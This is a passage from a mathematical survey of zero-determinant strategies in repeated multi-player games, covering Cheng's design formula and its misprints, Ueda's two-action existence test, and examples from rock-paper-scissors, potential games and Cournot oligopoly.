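If $s$ is the last row, the determinant can contain all players' Press-Dyson vectors at once, except those for each player's last action. The row sum for player $i$ and action $j$ goes in the row where player $i$ takes action $j$ and everyone else takes their last action. In the 2 × 3 × 2 game, row 6 then contains player 1's vector, rows 8 and 10 contain player 2's two vectors, and row 11 contains player 3's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rule puts the two players' vectors in rows CD and DC, which correspond to the second and third columns of the 2012 determinant.

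### Why the designer never needs L

$L$ grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so $L$ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with more than a million entries. With three actions each, there are 59,049 profiles and about 3.5 billion entries, which would take about 28 gigabytes to store at eight bytes each.

A player who wants to enforce a payoff relation does not need to build the matrix $L$, which would require knowing every opponent's strategy. The row-sum lemma removes the other players' probabilities, leaving only the player's own table $L_i$ and the payoff vectors. With ten players, $L_i$ has 1,024 free entries if each player has two actions and 118,098 if each has three.

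The whole matrix matters only for finding where on the enforced line the payoffs fall against particular opponents, which depends on $u$. Even then, the game can be simulated without storing the matrix, because each round needs only one column from each player's table. With ten players and two actions, that is ten cooperation probabilities per round.

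## 2021 to 2023: the design formula and its rationality conditions

By Akin's identity, player $i$'s Press-Dyson vector $p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}$ averages 0 in the long run, whatever the other players do. If the player makes this vector proportional to a combination of the payoff vectors, that combination also averages 0. Cheng turned this into a design formula for any finite game.

### The formula

Suppose player $i$ wants to enforce the relation $\ell(Ec_1, \dots, Ec_n, 1) = 0$, where $\ell$ is a linear function. To hold player 1's average at 4, for example, player $i$ takes $\ell = Ec_1 - 4$. Putting the payoff vectors in place of the expected payoffs, and the vector of ones in place of the constant 1, gives a list of $\kappa$ numbers. In the example the list is $V_1 - 4\cdot\mathbf{1}$, the amount by which each profile puts player 1 above or below 4. The formula is

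$$p_{i,j} = \mu\,\ell(V_1, \dots, V_n, \mathbf{1}) + \xi_{i,j}, \qquad \mu \neq 0.$$

Subtracting $\xi_{i,j}$ from both sides leaves the Press-Dyson vector on the left, so $\mu\,\ell(Ec_1, \dots, Ec_n, 1) = 0$. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the relation.

As a procedure, the design has five steps:

1. Write the target relation as $\ell = 0$ and compute the number $\ell^r$ for every profile $s^r$.
2. Assign the relation to one of the player's own actions, $j$.
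3. Choose the scale $\mu$, multiply every $\ell^r$ by it, and add 1 wherever the player has just played $j$.
4. Repeat for any further relations, using a different action for each. A player with $k_i$ actions has room for at most $k_i - 1$.
5. Check that the results are probabilities, and divide what is left after each profile among the remaining actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, assigning $V_2 - 2\cdot\mathbf{1} = (1, 3, -2, -1)$ to cooperation with $\mu = -0.2$ gives back the equalizer $(0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$.

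Guo had already used the single-action idea for two players in 2014, and Hilbe and colleagues' formula for groups is the two-action case. Cheng's version allows any number of players and actions, and several relations at once.

### When the numbers are probabilities

Nothing in the formula keeps its results between 0 and 1. Cheng therefore adds two rationality conditions, which Cheng and Li call permissibility. After every profile:

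- each designed probability $p_{i,j}^r$ must lie between 0 and 1;
- the designed probabilities together must add up to at most 1.

For a single relation, the second condition follows from the first, which restricts both the sign and the size of $\mu\ell^r$. After a profile in which player $i$ played $j$, the formula gives $1 + \mu\ell^r$, which is a probability only if $\mu\ell^r$ lies between −1 and 0. After any other profile, it gives $\mu\ell^r$, which must lie between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is positive, $\ell$ must therefore be at most 0 wherever the player has just played $j$ and at least 0 everywhere else. If $\mu$ is negative, these signs are reversed, as in the equalizer above.

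If the signs are right, the only remaining requirement is

$$|\mu| \le \frac{1}{\max_r |\ell^r|}.$$

For the equalizer the largest number is 3, so $|\mu|$ can be at most $\tfrac13$. Ueda uses this largest scale in a general construction, and any smaller scale of the same sign also works. A smaller scale slows the player's reactions and raises the bound on the relation's total error, $1/|\mu|$. Reducing the scale cannot fix a wrong sign, because a negative number stays negative when it is scaled down.

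### Holding two players at once

Cheng illustrates the formula with a three-player game in which the players have 2, 3 and 2 actions. Player 2 has three actions, enough to hold both opponents at fixed averages. The targets are $Ec_1 = 4$, assigned to action 1, and $Ec_3 = 3$, assigned to action 2. Both scales are 0.1:

$$p_{2,1} = 0.1\,(V_1 - 4\cdot\mathbf{1}) + \xi_{2,1}, \qquad p_{2,2} = 0.1\,(V_3 - 3\cdot\mathbf{1}) + \xi_{2,2}.$$

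Action 3 gets the remaining probability. The table also shows how far each profile puts players 1 and 3 above or below their targets, so adding 4 and 3 to those two columns gives their payoffs:

| Last profile | $V_1 - 4$ | $V_3 - 3$ | Player 2 takes action 1 next | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | −7 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| (1,1,2) | −4.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| (1,2,1) | 2 | −9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
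| (1,2,2) | 5 | −8.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| (1,3,1) | 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| (1,3,2) | 3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (2,1,1) | −8 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| (2,1,2) | −8.5 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| (2,2,1) | 1 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| (2,2,2) | 2.5 | −6.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| (2,3,1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| (2,3,2) | 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Every entry is a valid probability. The signs in the second and third columns show that player 2's action 1 always puts player 1's payoff below its target of 4 and player 3's above its target of 3. Action 2 puts player 1's payoff above 4 and player 3's below 3, and action 3 puts both above their targets. Player 2 can therefore use action 1 to hold down player 1's payoff and action 2 to hold down player 3's. The further player 1's payoff was above 4 in the last round, the more likely player 2 is to switch to action 1.

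Weighting the payoffs by the stationary distribution that Cheng computes for one pair of opponents, and grouping the terms by player 2's action, gives

$$Ec_1 = -0.881 + 2.235 + 2.646 = 4.000, \qquad Ec_3 = 1.953 - 1.327 + 2.374 = 3.000.$$

Player 2's own average, which the strategy does not fix, is 2.60.

Cheng prints the example's second formula with $+0.3$ where the probabilities require $-0.3$. With $+0.3$, the probability of action 2 after (1,1,1) would be $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$. Cheng and Li keep the wrong sign and give the second target as −3, which they also label as player 2's payoff. The 2024 journal version still has both errors. No strategy could hold player 3 at −3. If player 1 always takes action 2 and player 3 always takes action 1, player 3 gets 8.5, 0 or 4.5 depending on player 2's action, so player 3's average is never below 0.

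### Scales that depend on each other

A player enforcing one relation can always make the scale small enough if the signs are right, but when the player enforces two relations, the relative size of the scales also matters. Let $\mu_1$ be the scale for player 1's payoff and $\mu_2$ the scale for player 3's.

After the profile (1,1,1), player 2 leaves action 1 with probability $7\mu_1$ and moves to action 2 with probability $6\mu_2$. Player 2 cannot move to action 2 more often than they leave action 1, so $6\mu_2 \le 7\mu_1$. After (1,2,2), player 2 leaves action 2 with probability $8.5\mu_2$ and moves to action 1 with probability $5\mu_1$, so $5\mu_1 \le 8.5\mu_2$. The other profiles in which player 2 took action 1 or 2 set weaker limits, and the result is

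$$\frac{10}{17} \le \frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1} \le \frac{7}{6}.$$

Lowering one scale alone can therefore make a valid design invalid. If player 2 halves $\mu_1$ to 0.05 and leaves $\mu_2$ at 0.1, the probabilities of actions 1 and 2 after (1,1,1) become 0.65 and 0.6. Each is a valid probability, but they add up to 1.25, so action 3 would need a probability of −0.25.

The ratio of the scales comes from a third sign test, on the Press-Dyson vector for action 3. The three actions' vectors add up to 0, so this one must be $-\mu_1(V_1 - 4\cdot\mathbf{1}) - \mu_2(V_3 - 3\cdot\mathbf{1})$. Its entries must be 0 or positive after actions 1 and 2, and their signs depend only on the ratio.

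The scales $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ have the same upper limits as when each relation is enforced alone, $\mu_1 \le 2/17$ and $\mu_2 \le 1/9$. Player 2 can use both maximum values together because their ratio, $\mu_2/\mu_1 = 17/18$, is allowed. After $T$ rounds, player 1's expected total then stays within 8.5 points of $4T$, and player 3's stays within 9 points of $3T$. With both scales at 0.1, each bound would be 10 points.

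Cheng and Li write that a player with $k_i$ actions can design $k_i - 1$ relations at will, but that number is only an upper limit, and the payoffs determine which relations the player can enforce together. In this example, player 2 can hold player 1's average payoff at 1, or player 3's, but not both. If player 1 always takes action 1 and player 3 always takes action 2, their payoffs add up to 4.5, 3.5 or 15, depending on player 2's action. Their average payoffs therefore add up to at least 3.5, but holding both at 1 would require a total of 2.

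Cheng lists designing valid strategies for complicated games as an open problem, and remarks that it means solving a set of linear inequalities. For given relations, the unknowns are the scales, and each of the player's probabilities after each profile must be 0 or more. This gives $\kappa k_i$ inequalities, or 36 in the example, which reduce to the four limits above. A standard linear-programming routine can solve far larger systems. The player's coefficients can also be unknowns, because the formula is also linear in the products of the scale and the coefficients.

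### An extortion example and its misprint

Cheng's second example uses other payoffs in a game of the same size. Player 2 wants a surplus over 1 that is 1.1 times player 1's and 1.2 times player 3's:

$$Ec_2 - 1 = 1.1\,(Ec_1 - 1), \qquad Ec_2 - 1 = 1.2\,(Ec_3 - 1).$$

Moving everything to the left side gives two lists of numbers, $\ell_1 = V_2 - 1.1V_1 + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}$ and $\ell_2 = V_2 - 1.2V_3 + 0.2\cdot\mathbf{1}$. Cheng's scales are 0.05 and 0.1. The payoffs and the resulting probabilities are:

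| Last profile | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Player 3's payoff | Player 2 takes action 1 next | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 16 | 3 | −2.9 | 0.275 | 0.668 |
| (1,1,2) | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| (1,2,1) | −4 | −1 | 6.8 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| (1,2,2) | −8 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.445 | 0.168 |
| (1,3,1) | −2 | 5 | 2 | 0.365 | 0.28 |
| (1,3,2) | −10.3 | −6 | −9.4 | 0.2715 | 0.548 |
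| (2,1,1) | 11.4 | −4 | −8.2 | 0.178 | 0.604 |
| (2,1,2) | 18.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1375 | 0.272 |
| (2,2,1) | 1.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 0.089 | 0.768 |
| (2,2,2) | −3 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.22 | 0.388 |
| (2,3,1) | −2.5 | −1 | −2 | 0.0925 | 0.16 |
| (2,3,2) | 1.5 | 7 | 2.3 | 0.2725 | 0.444 |

The probabilities satisfy both rationality conditions. The largest sum is 0.943, after (1,1,1), and the ratio of the scales is 2, within the permitted range of about 1.07 to 2.17.

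The papers assign the second relation to action 3, but the probabilities they give are for action 2, and only action 2 passes the sign test. After (1,3,1), for instance, $\ell_2$ is 2.8, so assigning the relation to action 3 would make the probability of repeating that action $1 + 0.28 = 1.28$.

They also print player 2's seventh payoff, for the profile (2,1,1), as 4, but both printed probabilities after this profile, 0.178 and 0.604, require −4. With 4, the formula gives 0.578 and 1.404, and 1.404 is too large to be a probability.

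With the misprint, no pair of scales satisfies the conditions. Lowering $\mu_2$ to 0.07 turns 1.404 into 0.983, which satisfies the first condition, but the two probabilities then add up to 1.561. The profile (2,1,1) now requires $\mu_2 \le 0.60\,\mu_1$, while (1,2,2) still requires $\mu_2 \ge 1.07\,\mu_1$.

With the misprinted payoff, no strategy of any kind could enforce the two relations. Suppose player 1 always takes action 2 and player 3 always takes action 1. Depending on player 2's action, the pair $(\ell_1, \ell_2)$ is then (−8.44, 14.04), (1.78, −2.32) or (1.85, 1.6). Each time, $1.5\,\ell_1 + \ell_2$ is at least 0.35, so $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ cannot both average 0.

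With the correct payoff, player 2's strategy gives these averages against opponents who never change their actions:

| Actions that players 1 and 3 always take | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Player 3's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.33 | 2.47 | 2.22 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.69 | −0.86 | −0.55 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 2 and 2 | 3.55 | 3.81 | 3.34 |

The relations hold in every row, but player 2 comes out ahead in only two. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, an extortioner's baseline is the payoff for mutual defection, and no opponent can push the extortioner below it. The baseline of 1 in Cheng's game offers no such guarantee. When the surpluses are negative, factors above 1 make player 2 lose the most. The formula enforces the relation the designer chooses, but whether that relation is profitable depends on the rest of the game.

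### Relations that no single action can carry

The design formula assigns each relation to one action, but the identity does not require this. In the three-action donation game, for example, player X can hold Y's average payoff at 2 only by giving the actions different weights. So a player may be able to enforce a relation even if they fail the sign test for every action.

Ueda (2023), in *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, gives a rule for such cases. The player arranges the actions in a line and moves at most one step along it per round. Let $B$ be the quantity that should average 0, and $W$ its largest absolute value. The player moves one step with probability $|B|/W$, using the value of $B$ from the last round, in one direction if $B$ was positive and in the other if it was negative.

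Suppose X wants to hold Y at 2 points in the donation game. If X gave $x$ units and Y gave $y$, then $B = 3x - y - 2$, and $W = 4$. X gives one unit less next time with probability $B/4$ if Y got more than 2 points, and one unit more with probability $|B|/4$ if Y got less. If Y always gives 2 units, X moves from 2 units to 1 with probability 1/2 and from 1 unit to 2 with probability 1/4. X thus gives 2 units in a third of rounds and 1 unit in the rest, so X gives 4/3 units on average and Y averages $4 - 2 = 2$ points.

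The proof uses the expected change in X's gift from one round to the next, which is $-B/4$. The gift always stays between 0 and 2, so its average change tends to 0, and so does the average of $B$. Since X cannot give more than 2 units or less than none, the rule works only if Y is never below the target after X gives 2 and never above it after X gives nothing. Both conditions hold in this case.

Ueda compares the rule to feedback control, in which a device such as a thermostat keeps correcting deviations from a set value. The comparison also fits the design formula, where player 2 reacts to player 1's last payoff in proportion to how far that payoff was from 4.

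### Does a valid strategy always work?

After the rationality conditions, Cheng raises a further question: whether a strategy with valid probabilities actually enforces its relation, which Cheng calls being effective. The theorem in the 2021 paper says that it does if and only if the transition matrix $L$ satisfies two conditions. The powers $L^t$ must converge to a matrix whose columns all equal the same distribution $u$, and $L - I$ must have rank $\kappa - 1$. In terms of play, the probabilities of the profiles must settle at the same values whatever happened in the first round. (The rank condition adds nothing, because it follows from the convergence. If $Lx = x$, then $L^t x = x$ for every $t$, so $x$ must be a multiple of $u$.)

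These conditions are sufficient, but they are not necessary. Take the pinning strategy from the first example, and suppose that players 1 and 3 each repeat their own first action for ever. Each of the four possible pairs of first actions leads to a separate long-run distribution, and $L - I$ has rank 8 instead of 11. Player 2 still gets both relations in all four cases:

| Actions that players 1 and 3 keep repeating | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Player 3's average |
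|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 2.44 | 3 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 7.16 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.97 | 3 |

The relation also holds when the probabilities never converge. For example, if player 1 uses tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and player 2 always does the opposite of player 1's last move, play cycles through CC, CD, DD and DC forever, so the powers of $L$ do not converge. Both players average 2.25, and tit-for-tat equalizes the payoffs as usual.

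Cheng's proof has a gap where Cheng infers that the relation fails if the rank is below $\kappa - 1$. In that case, every entry of the adjugate matrix is 0, and the determinant argument reduces to $0 = 0$. This shows only that the determinant argument does not prove the relation, which follows from Akin's identity without determinants. Ueda and Tanaka had already stated the identity in 2018 for stationary distributions that may depend on the initial condition.

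Cheng and Li partly corrected the claim. They write in a remark that the existence of the stationary distribution is only a sufficient condition, and cite Akin for how to replace it with an average over time. They now state in their theorem that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a stationary distribution to exist. Taken literally, this is also wrong, because every finite Markov chain has at least one. The conditions concern whether the distribution is unique and whether the chain converges to it. In the abstract, they still claim a necessary and sufficient condition for the strategies to be "available", their word for effective.

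Cheng and Li also offer a two-player, two-action example to show that valid probabilities are not enough, but the example can meet both conditions. Each player cooperates only after rounds in which player 2 cooperated, and then only with some probability. Cheng and Li argue that the powers of $L$ cannot converge as required, because a block of zeros in $L$ remains in every power. But if the cooperation probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the players sooner or later both defect and never cooperate again, so every column of $L^t$ tends to $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. If player 1 uses the extortionate strategy $(9/13, 0, 7/13, 0)$, with factor 3, both players average 1, so both surpluses are 0 and the relation holds.

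Uniqueness does matter for the payoffs that the relation leaves open. Player 2's average in the last table ranges from 0.44 to 7.16, depending on what the other two did in the first round. Cheng and Li note that no player can guarantee the two conditions alone. This limits player 2's control over its own payoff, but not over the two relations, which it can enforce without help from the other players.

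Cheng and Li also advise designers to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, which keeps $L$ away from the exceptional cases. The advice does not guarantee uniqueness, since all of player 2's probabilities in the pinning example lie strictly between 0 and 1. Following it would also rule out extortionate and generous strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, because extortionate strategies need a probability of exactly 0 after mutual defection and generous ones need a probability of exactly 1 after mutual cooperation.

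## 2022 to 2026: which games allow such strategies

A player may still be able to enforce a relation that fails the design formula's sign test, so ruling out a relation requires a test that covers all combinations of Press-Dyson vectors. Ueda and Tanaka left finding such a test as an open problem, and Ueda solved it in 2022 for every finite game without discounting.

### A test with two actions

Let $B$ be a linear combination of the payoff vectors and a constant that is not 0 at every profile. Player $i$ has a zero-determinant strategy that makes $B$ average 0 if and only if two different actions $h$ and $l$ of player $i$ satisfy

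$$B(h, a) \le 0 \le B(l, a) \quad \text{for every combination } a \text{ of the other players' actions.}$$

McAvoy and Hauert had found this condition for players who restrict themselves to two actions. By Ueda's theorem, a player who uses more actions cannot enforce any additional relations.

Half of the proof follows from the weights. If player $i$ gives every action a weight and enforces $B$, then $B$ equals the expected weight of the next action minus the weight of the action just taken. After the action with the highest weight, the next action's expected weight cannot be higher, so $B$ is at most 0 whatever the others did. After the action with the lowest weight, it cannot be lower, so $B$ is at least 0. The two actions differ, because equal weights would make $B$ zero everywhere.

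For the converse, Ueda constructs a strategy. Action $h$ gets weight 1, action $l$ gets weight −1 and all others get weight 0. Let $W$ be the largest absolute value of $B$. The player repeats the last action except in these cases:

- After $h$ or $l$, the player switches with probability $|B|/W$ to one of the other actions with weight 0, chosen at random.
- After an action with weight 0, the player switches with probability $|B|/W$, to $h$ if $B$ was positive and to $l$ if it was negative.

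In each case the expected weight changes by $B/W$, so $B$ averages 0. A player with only two actions switches directly between them with probability $|B|/W$.

To use this strategy, a player needs to know only their own last action and the last value of $B$. To pin an opponent's payoff, for example, they need to know that payoff but not the other players' actions.

With three actions, this rule is the same as Ueda's later rule, which moves one step at a time along a line of actions. With four or more, the player jumps straight to $h$ or $l$, and the expected total of $B$ stays within $2W$ of 0. The bound for Ueda's rule is $(k_i-1)W$.

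### Floors and ceilings

The test gives the exact range of values at which player $i$ can pin player $k$'s average payoff. The floor and ceiling of each of player $i$'s actions are the lowest and highest payoffs player $k$ can get when player $i$ plays it. The range runs from the lowest ceiling up to the highest floor, as long as these belong to different actions. Nakamura and Ueda (2026), in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma game*, write the general test in the same way, as a condition on the maximum of the minima and the minimum of the maxima of $B$.

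In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent gets at most 1 if the player defects and at least 3 if the player cooperates, which gives the familiar range from 1 to 3.

In Cheng's first three-player example, player 2's actions have these floors and ceilings:

| Player 2's action | Player 1's payoff | Player 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 to −0.5 | 5 to 9 |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | −6 to 0 |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | 4.5 to 8 |

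Player 2 can therefore fix player 1's average payoff at any value from −0.5 to 5, and player 3's at any value from 0 to 5. Cheng and Li's design formula covers the full range for player 1, but only values up to 4.5 for player 3. For a target of 4.8, action 3 sometimes leaves player 3 above the target and sometimes below it, so the formula's sign conditions fail whichever action is used to enforce the relation.

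### A relation the formula cannot reach

A smaller game shows the gap more plainly. Player 1 has three actions, player 2 has two, and player 2's payoffs are:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |

Player 1 wants to hold player 2's average payoff at 0, so $B$ is player 2's payoff. The formula requires $B$ to have one sign after the chosen action and the opposite sign after both of the others. No action meets this condition, because $B$ takes both signs after action 3. The formula therefore gives a negative probability for every choice of action and scale.

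But the two-action test succeeds, with action 1 as $h$ and action 2 as $l$. Since $W = 1$, Ueda's construction leaves nothing to chance:

- After action 1 or 2, player 1 takes action 3.
- After action 3, player 1 takes action 1 if player 2 chose their first action, and action 2 if player 2 chose their second.

Player 1 lets player 2 win or lose a point in one round and reverses that result in the next. If play starts with action 3, player 2's total is 0 after every even round.

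The formula does work if player 1 drops action 3 and applies it to the remaining game, which here means alternating between actions 1 and 2. Ueda's *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, published in a journal in 2025, proves that whenever a zero-determinant strategy enforces a relation, a strategy restricted to two actions also enforces it.

Dropping actions can greatly reduce a player's own payoff, though. Suppose action 3 gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and actions 1 and 2 give 0. Player 1 averages 0 by alternating between actions 1 and 2, but 2.5 with the strategy that takes action 3 every second round. Player 2 averages 0 against both strategies.

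### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the players' payoffs sum to zero and every combination reduces to $B = \alpha V_1 + \gamma$. Each of player 1's actions wins once, loses once and ties once, so for each action $B$ takes the values $\gamma + \alpha$, $\gamma - \alpha$ and $\gamma$. An action for which $B$ is never positive exists only if $\gamma \le -|\alpha|$, and one for which $B$ is never negative exists only if $\gamma \ge |\alpha|$. Both conditions hold only if $\alpha = \gamma = 0$, so rock-paper-scissors has no zero-determinant strategy.

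Ueda and Tanaka had already proved this with a longer argument that uses the symmetry of the game and the fact that enforced relations never contradict each other. They also took their three-action game, in which a single player fixes both average payoffs, and changed the payoffs to make it zero-sum. The zero-sum version does have such a strategy. It passes the test because action 1 never loses and action 2 never wins.

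A rock-paper-scissors player can still hold both players' average payoffs at 0, whatever the opponent does, by picking each action with probability 1/3 in every round. This strategy is not zero-determinant, because no combination of its Press-Dyson vectors equals a combination of the payoff vectors and a constant. Its three actions cancel out on average within each round, whereas a zero-determinant strategy corrects the last round's result in later ones. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (Ueda and Fujita, 2025) applies the two-action test to games in which such random mixtures count as actions.

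### Cycles and imitation

Rock-paper-scissors has no zero-determinant strategies because its actions beat each other in a circle. A two-player symmetric game is a generalized rock-paper-scissors game if it has a set of actions in which every action earns less than some other action in the set when the two meet. Ueda proved that a player can enforce equal average payoffs in any two-player symmetric game without such a set.

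Every set of actions now contains at least one that never earns less than its opponent within that set. The proof ranks the actions by placing such an action from the full list first, then one from the remaining actions, and so on. The first action never earns less than its opponent, and the last never earns more, because every action ranked above it was unbeaten in a set that included it. These two actions pass the test for $B = V_1 - V_2$. In the three-action donation game, giving nothing ranks first and giving 2 units ranks last.

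The theorem also requires that the two payoffs are not always equal. In an example from Ueda's later paper, each player chooses between two actions, and both get 1 if their actions match and −1 if they don't. This game has no cycle, but $V_1 - V_2$ is zero everywhere and each action can produce either payoff, so no zero-determinant strategy exists.

The absence of cycles also protects players who imitate. An imitation strategy is unbeatable if the opponent's total lead stays bounded however long the game lasts. Ueda reports that Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper showed that a symmetric game has such a strategy exactly when it is not a generalized rock-paper-scissors game. One example is to copy the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned more than the player in that round. Equal-payoff zero-determinant strategies are also unbeatable, so in games without cycles a player can use either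 method to avoid exploitation.

However, the two classes of games are not the same. Ueda adds two actions to rock-paper-scissors that give both players 0 against any action. The game still contains the rock-paper-scissors cycle, but each new action satisfies both parts of the test. A player who uses Ueda's construction and starts with rock repeats it until someone wins a round, then plays one of the new actions from then on. Both players average 0, and neither leads by more than one point.

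*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2022) defines a class of symmetric games with more than two players that extends the idea of having no cycles. Every game in this class has an unbeatable zero-determinant strategy, and imitation is also unbeatable in it. The public goods game is the simplest example.

### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function of the profile tracks everyone's incentives: whenever one player alone changes their action, their payoff changes by as much as the function does. With two players, this means that both payoffs share a common part, and each player also gets an amount that depends only on their own action:

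$$V_1(a_1,a_2) = f_1(a_1) + c(a_1,a_2), \qquad V_2(a_1,a_2) = f_2(a_2) + c(a_1,a_2).$$

The common part drops out of the difference, which leaves $f_1(a_1) - f_2(a_2)$. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the midpoints between the highest and lowest values of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Ueda proves that the player whose own function has the wider range can enforce

$$Ec_1 - m_1 = Ec_2 - m_2.$$

This player can choose between two extreme actions to push the difference far enough in either direction to outweigh anything the other player does. If the ranges are equal, both players can enforce the relation. The only exception is a game in which both functions are constant, so the players' interests coincide completely.

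Ueda's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players have different payoffs. Suppose player 1 has the usual payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, while player 2 gets 7, 5, 1 and 0 in the corresponding cases. This is a potential game, and player 1 has the wider range, 7 points against 5. Player 1 can enforce $Ec_1 = Ec_2 - 1$ with the strategy

$$\left(\tfrac56,\ 0,\ 1,\ \tfrac16\right),$$

which is close to tit-for-tat. Against a player who always cooperates, the averages are 3.29 and 4.29. Against one who always defects, they are 0.86 and 1.86. Player 1 is always exactly one point behind, which is less attractive than equality but no opponent can make it worse. Player 2 cannot enforce this relation.

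The proof depends on the common part cancelling out, which happens only with two players. Ueda leaves open whether the result extends to potential games with more players.

### Firms that choose quantities

In 2025, Nakamura and Ueda listed the Cournot oligopoly among the games in which one player can use a zero-determinant strategy to make their own average payoff equal to the mean of the others'. In this standard economic model, several firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

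The two-action test shows how a firm can do it. Take three firms, and suppose that price minus unit cost is $12 - X$, where $X$ is total output. Firm 1 produces $x$ and the other two produce $m$ on average, so firm 1's lead over their mean profit is

$$B = (12 - x - 2m)(x - m).$$

If $x = 4$, then $B = 2(4-m)^2$, which is never negative. When the others produce less than 4 on average, the price is above cost and firm 1 sells more than they do. When they produce more, the price is below cost and firm 1 loses less than they do. If $x = 0$, then $B = -m(12 - 2m)$, which is never positive as long as no firm can produce more than 6.

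Firm 1 can therefore alternate between these two quantities. After producing 4, it produces nothing next time with probability $(4-m)^2/16$, and after producing nothing, it produces 4 with probability $m(6-m)/16$. Against rivals who each keep to one fixed quantity, the long-run averages are:

| What each of the other firms produces | How often firm 1 produces 4 | Average profit of every firm |
|---|---|---|
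| 1 | 36% | 8.57 |
| 2 | 67% | 10.67 |
| 3 | 90% | 7.20 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

If all three firms maximized their own profit in a single round, each would produce 3 and earn 9. If they colluded, each would produce 2 and earn 12. Rivals facing firm 1's strategy do best, among these fixed quantities, by producing the collusive 2. The strategy rewards them for producing less without any agreement between the firms, at their customers' expense.

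Whether firm 1 has such a strategy depends on how much each firm can produce. If the limit is 8 units, firm 1 cannot enforce equality, because none of its actions guarantees that it won't get ahead. If it produces nothing, it gets ahead when the other two produce enough to push the price below cost. If it produces anything from 1 to 8 units, it gets ahead when the others produce nothing. This obstacle disappears if the limit is 12 units or more, because firm 1 can then flood the market, which guarantees that it never does better than the others.

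### Searching for a relation

The examples so far start with a relation and check whether a player can enforce it. A designer can also treat the relation's coefficients as unknowns, as in the design formula. For a chosen pair of actions $h$ and $l$, the test is a list of inequalities that are linear in the coefficients, one for each combination of the other players' actions with $h$ and one for each combination with $l$.

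In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, let $B = \alpha V_1 + \beta V_2 + \gamma\mathbf{1}$, with cooperation as $h$ and defection as $l$. The conditions are

$$3\alpha + 3\beta + \gamma \le 0, \qquad 5\beta + \gamma \le 0, \qquad 5\alpha + \gamma \ge 0, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma \ge 0.$$

If two sets of coefficients satisfy these inequalities, so does any sum of them with positive weights. The solutions therefore form a cone, and solving the inequalities two at a time as equations finds its four edges:

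| Relation | $B$ | Player X's strategy at the largest scale | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_X = s_Y$ | $s_X - s_Y$ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Tit-for-tat |
| $2s_X + 3s_Y = 15$ | $15 - 2s_X - 3s_Y$ | (1, 1, 1/2, 1) | Never stops cooperating |
| $s_X + 4s_Y = 5$ | $5 - s_X - 4s_Y$ | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | Never resumes cooperating |
| $s_X + s_Y = 5$ | $5 - s_X - s_Y$ | (2/3, 1, 0, 1) | Repeats the last action whenever the players' actions differed |

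Every relation that a zero-determinant strategy can enforce in this game is a weighted sum of these four. Extortion with factor 3, for example, is 1.4 times the first plus 0.4 times the third:

$$1.4\,(s_X - s_Y) + 0.4\,(5 - s_X - 4s_Y) = (s_X - 1) - 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

Pinning Y at 2 takes 0.3 times the first, 0.1 times the second and 0.1 times the third.

In larger games, linear programming can do the search. With ten players and three actions each, a player has only three pairs of actions to try, because swapping $h$ and $l$ just reverses the sign of $B$. Each pair gives 39,366 inequalities in 11 unknowns, which a computer can solve easily. The designer fixes one coefficient at a nonzero value to exclude the all-zero solution, and can then optimize for a goal, such as pinning an opponent's payoff as high as possible.

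This search finds one relation at a time. A player who enforces two relations also enforces every combination of them, so each combination must pass the test too. In Cheng's example, player 2 can fix the sum of player 1's and player 3's average payoffs only at values from 5 to 9.5. Cheng's targets add up to 7, which is within this range. Player 2 can fix either opponent's average payoff at 5, but not both at once, because the sum would be 10.

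## 2015 to 2026: discounting, errors and longer memory

Earlier results mostly assume that the game never ends, that later rounds matter as much as early ones, and that players see and carry out every action correctly. Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Karl Sigmund dropped the first two assumptions for two-player games in 2015, and McAvoy and Hauert did the same for arbitrary sets of actions.

### The first round gets a weight

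Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ. The game then lasts $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average, and round $t$ takes place with probability $\delta^{t-1}$. The same weights describe players who value each round δ times as much as the one before. Scaled to add up to 1, they give the average distribution

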